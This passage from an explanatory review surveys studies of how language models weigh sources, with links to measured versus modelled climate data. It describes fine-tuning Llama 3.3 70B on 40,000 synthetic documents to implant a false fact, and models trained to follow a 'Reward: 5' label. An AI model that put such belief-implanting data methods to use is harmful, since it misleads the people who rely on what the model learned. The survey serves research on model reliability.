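In a later experiment with realistic documents, the apparent source had almost no effect on whether a model adopted false claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about an invented fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. One version of the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to invented ones, and a third removed all signs of affiliation. The model adopted the false facts equally well from all three. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced adoption somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

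This does not contradict the alias experiment. The random tags had a record of being right or wrong in the training data, while the institutions had only the reputation the model had learned earlier. All 40,000 documents also agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. With so much repetition, a moderate difference in credibility might not show. A comparison would be more sensitive if the two sources disagreed, or if it used between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, the range in which adoption of the facts typically began.

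Slocum and colleagues found that clear, direct statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism. A reanalysis or a modelled country series has similar qualities, since one formula produces all its values and it has no gaps. If the finding carries over to such data, a language model would absorb them easily for reasons that have little to do with their accuracy.

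After training, the researchers warned the model that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. For most kinds of fact, this only slightly reduced the share of answers that agreed with the false claim. The warning worked better for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

### Errors that follow a rule

Without source labels, a model can rely only on the pattern of the errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability it assigns to all the solutions the error generator could produce.

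When the errors were random, the largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the time. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, it did so 48.8 per cent of the time, just under 50 because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution in either case.

Many earlier studies compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. The same model was right 87.4 per cent of the time on that measure, but much of that score comes from random errors dividing their probability among many answers. Krestnikov withdrew one of his earlier arguments for this reason.

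In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent when the model could predict the wrong solution from the problem. This agrees with the theory of inherited bias, in which unpredictable errors largely average out and predictable ones stay. One false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception. It left the correct solution with 55.6 per cent, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. Still, a model cannot be relied on to filter out regular errors by itself, and reanalyses and imputation formulas often produce such errors.

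Models may retain some information about the origin of their training data that is not in the text. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a language model in six stages, then examined its internal activity as it processed names from each stage. The average activity for each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training, and the model could also report this information directly. If a developer trains on model-derived data first and observations last, the order might leave a weak signal of which data is which, though a model might not use that signal to discount the earlier data.

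### A label that was never wrong

A model can also learn during training to rely on a label that later appears in prompts. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Every training question had the note "Reward: 5" beside the correct option and "Reward: 0" beside the others. When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it in 12 to 16 per cent.

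Notes with the nonsense word "Florp" had the same effect, so the choice of word did not matter. Telling the models to ignore the notes barely helped, and two of them still followed the misleading note in 97 and 100 per cent of cases. With the notes removed, the models answered 72 to 78 per cent of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

How often the models followed the note depended on how reliable it had been in training. On a set of school science questions, one of the models followed a misleading note in 94.6 per cent of cases if the note had always been right in training, and in 5.3 per cent if it had been right half the time.

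Both figures are close to what good weighting would produce. Without notes, the model trained with the half-reliable note answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly, so its own answer was usually a better guide than the note. A note that has never been wrong deserves more weight than an answer that is wrong one time in ten. Data assimilation would also favour an instrument whose error is assumed to be zero. The fault was in the training data, which contained no case where that note was wrong. A developer who labels values as "observed" could create the same problem by first removing every faulty reading. Training would then give the model no basis for discounting a reading with that label, even one from a broken thermometer.

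### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Models also favour some kinds of source without any special training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They first recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer with no sources given, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. This separates the effect of the source from any preference for the answer itself.

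Overall, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social-media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting tables, one from a government source and one from a social-media user, and then showed the user's table twice. The repetition shifted the models' answers toward the user's version by an average of 30 percentage points, enough for every model to favour it. The shift was 34 points when the second copy came from a different user. When a single copy was attributed to both users, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version.

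Good weighting would do nearly the opposite, because an independent report adds evidence that a copy of an earlier report does not. Similarly, five thermometers with a shared fault provide little more information than one. The finding concerns prompts, but copies are common in data too. A search for past temperatures in a given place could return several datasets that all derive from ERA5, and a language model might take their agreement as confirmation.

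Instructing models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but did not consistently restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and a table with no source, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79 per cent and kept 72.5 per cent of the original preference for the government. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

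### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

A model may rank sources correctly and still not act on the ranking. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models fictional documents written in the style of websites such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and 4chan, along with the web addresses. In one task, the only relevant document came from an untrustworthy site, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. In another, a good source and a poor one gave different numbers. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the poor source. All prompts told the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives error rates when the poor source was 4chan and any good source was Britannica.

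| Model | Poor source alone | Two sources in conflict | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

When Britannica and 4chan gave different numbers, OpenAI's o3 almost always used Britannica's, so it could distinguish the two sources. It still repeated 4chan's number nearly every time when that was the only one available. Many model-derived values also have no measurement to compare them with. A language model that behaves this way would report such a value as a fact even if it came with a cautionary label.

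In a test with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes replied that it did not know which of two contradictory details was right. When the researchers asked why, it said the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other, but it had not used this to choose between the details. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Models that reason before answering already made far fewer errors on contradictions.

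*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Learn2Discern, which distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to apply that judgement. The paper also cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models used a record of past exchanges to learn how far to rely on other models.

### Stated reliability

The most direct test of how models weight sources is to give them a source's accuracy as a number. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models, Gemma and Qwen, which option a predictor had chosen on a multiple-choice question and how often that predictor is right. Only the stated percentage changed between conditions.

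Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If there are four options and a source that is right with probability r spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong ones, its choice should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r).

A source with 75 per cent accuracy multiplies the odds of the option it chooses by 9. At 25 per cent, the factor is 1, so the advice should make no difference. At 5 per cent, the factor is 0.16, which makes the option much less likely, and at 0 per cent the model should rule it out.

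Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was 25 per cent, and even when it was 0 per cent. They also moved further on average at 1 per cent than at 5 per cent. Mentioning an option apparently made the models more likely to choose it, whatever the stated accuracy. Publishing an error estimate with each value may therefore not be enough for a language model to weight the values correctly.

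Asking a model to rate its sources has also helped little so far. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks an answer into separate claims, checks each against every retrieved document, and flags claims that some documents support and others contradict. The model then answers again with this information. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60 to 85.03 per cent. When the model also assessed the trustworthiness of each document before answering again, accuracy rose to 85.19 per cent. The published counts imply a test of a little under 800 questions, so the trust ratings added only one or two correct answers.

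### Measured against modelled

These experiments vary how often a source is right, how official or popular it is, or the accuracy attributed to it in the prompt. None gives a language model both an instrument's measurement and a physical or statistical model's estimate of the same quantity. They therefore don't show whether a language model would treat the two differently, or whether it would do so for good reasons.

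A reanalysis can be a better guide than a thermometer to the temperature of a whole grid cell, though the thermometer can be better for a single spot, so a general rule that measurements are better would not be a good reason to favour one source over another. Accuracy also varies within a single source. ERA5's winds, for example, are more accurate than its rain. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* notes that Learn2Discern's developers regard this variation between claims as a central weakness of overall source ratings. A language model that learned one level of reliability for everything labelled "ERA5" would rely too much on its rain data or too little on its wind data.

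A publisher's prestige can be misleading. Official bodies publish many imputed and modelled figures, such as the World Health Organization's mortality series for Nepal. A language model that gives more weight to institutions than to individuals might rely on such a series over a local survey reported by one researcher. The survey might be worse, but the publisher's reputation is not enough to establish that.

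Most of these tests also require the model to choose between incompatible answers, such as two names for one alias. With measurements, the best answer is often a compromise between the sources. In the earlier example of a 20 °C forecast and a 27 °C thermometer reading, the best estimate was about 22.5 °C, which neither source reported. A model could pass every test of choosing the better source and still be unable to produce this estimate.

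*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists source reliability under conflict as an unresolved question. It proposes tests that keep the candidate answers fixed, vary only details such as date, provenance and instructions, and count both justified and unjustified changes of answer. The same design would work for measured and modelled values. A researcher could give a model the two temperatures, swap which is attributed to the thermometer and which to the forecast, and ask about either the spot or the whole cell. If the model accounted for how the values were produced, its estimate for the spot would be closer to the thermometer's value than its estimate for the cell, whichever temperature was attributed to the thermometer.
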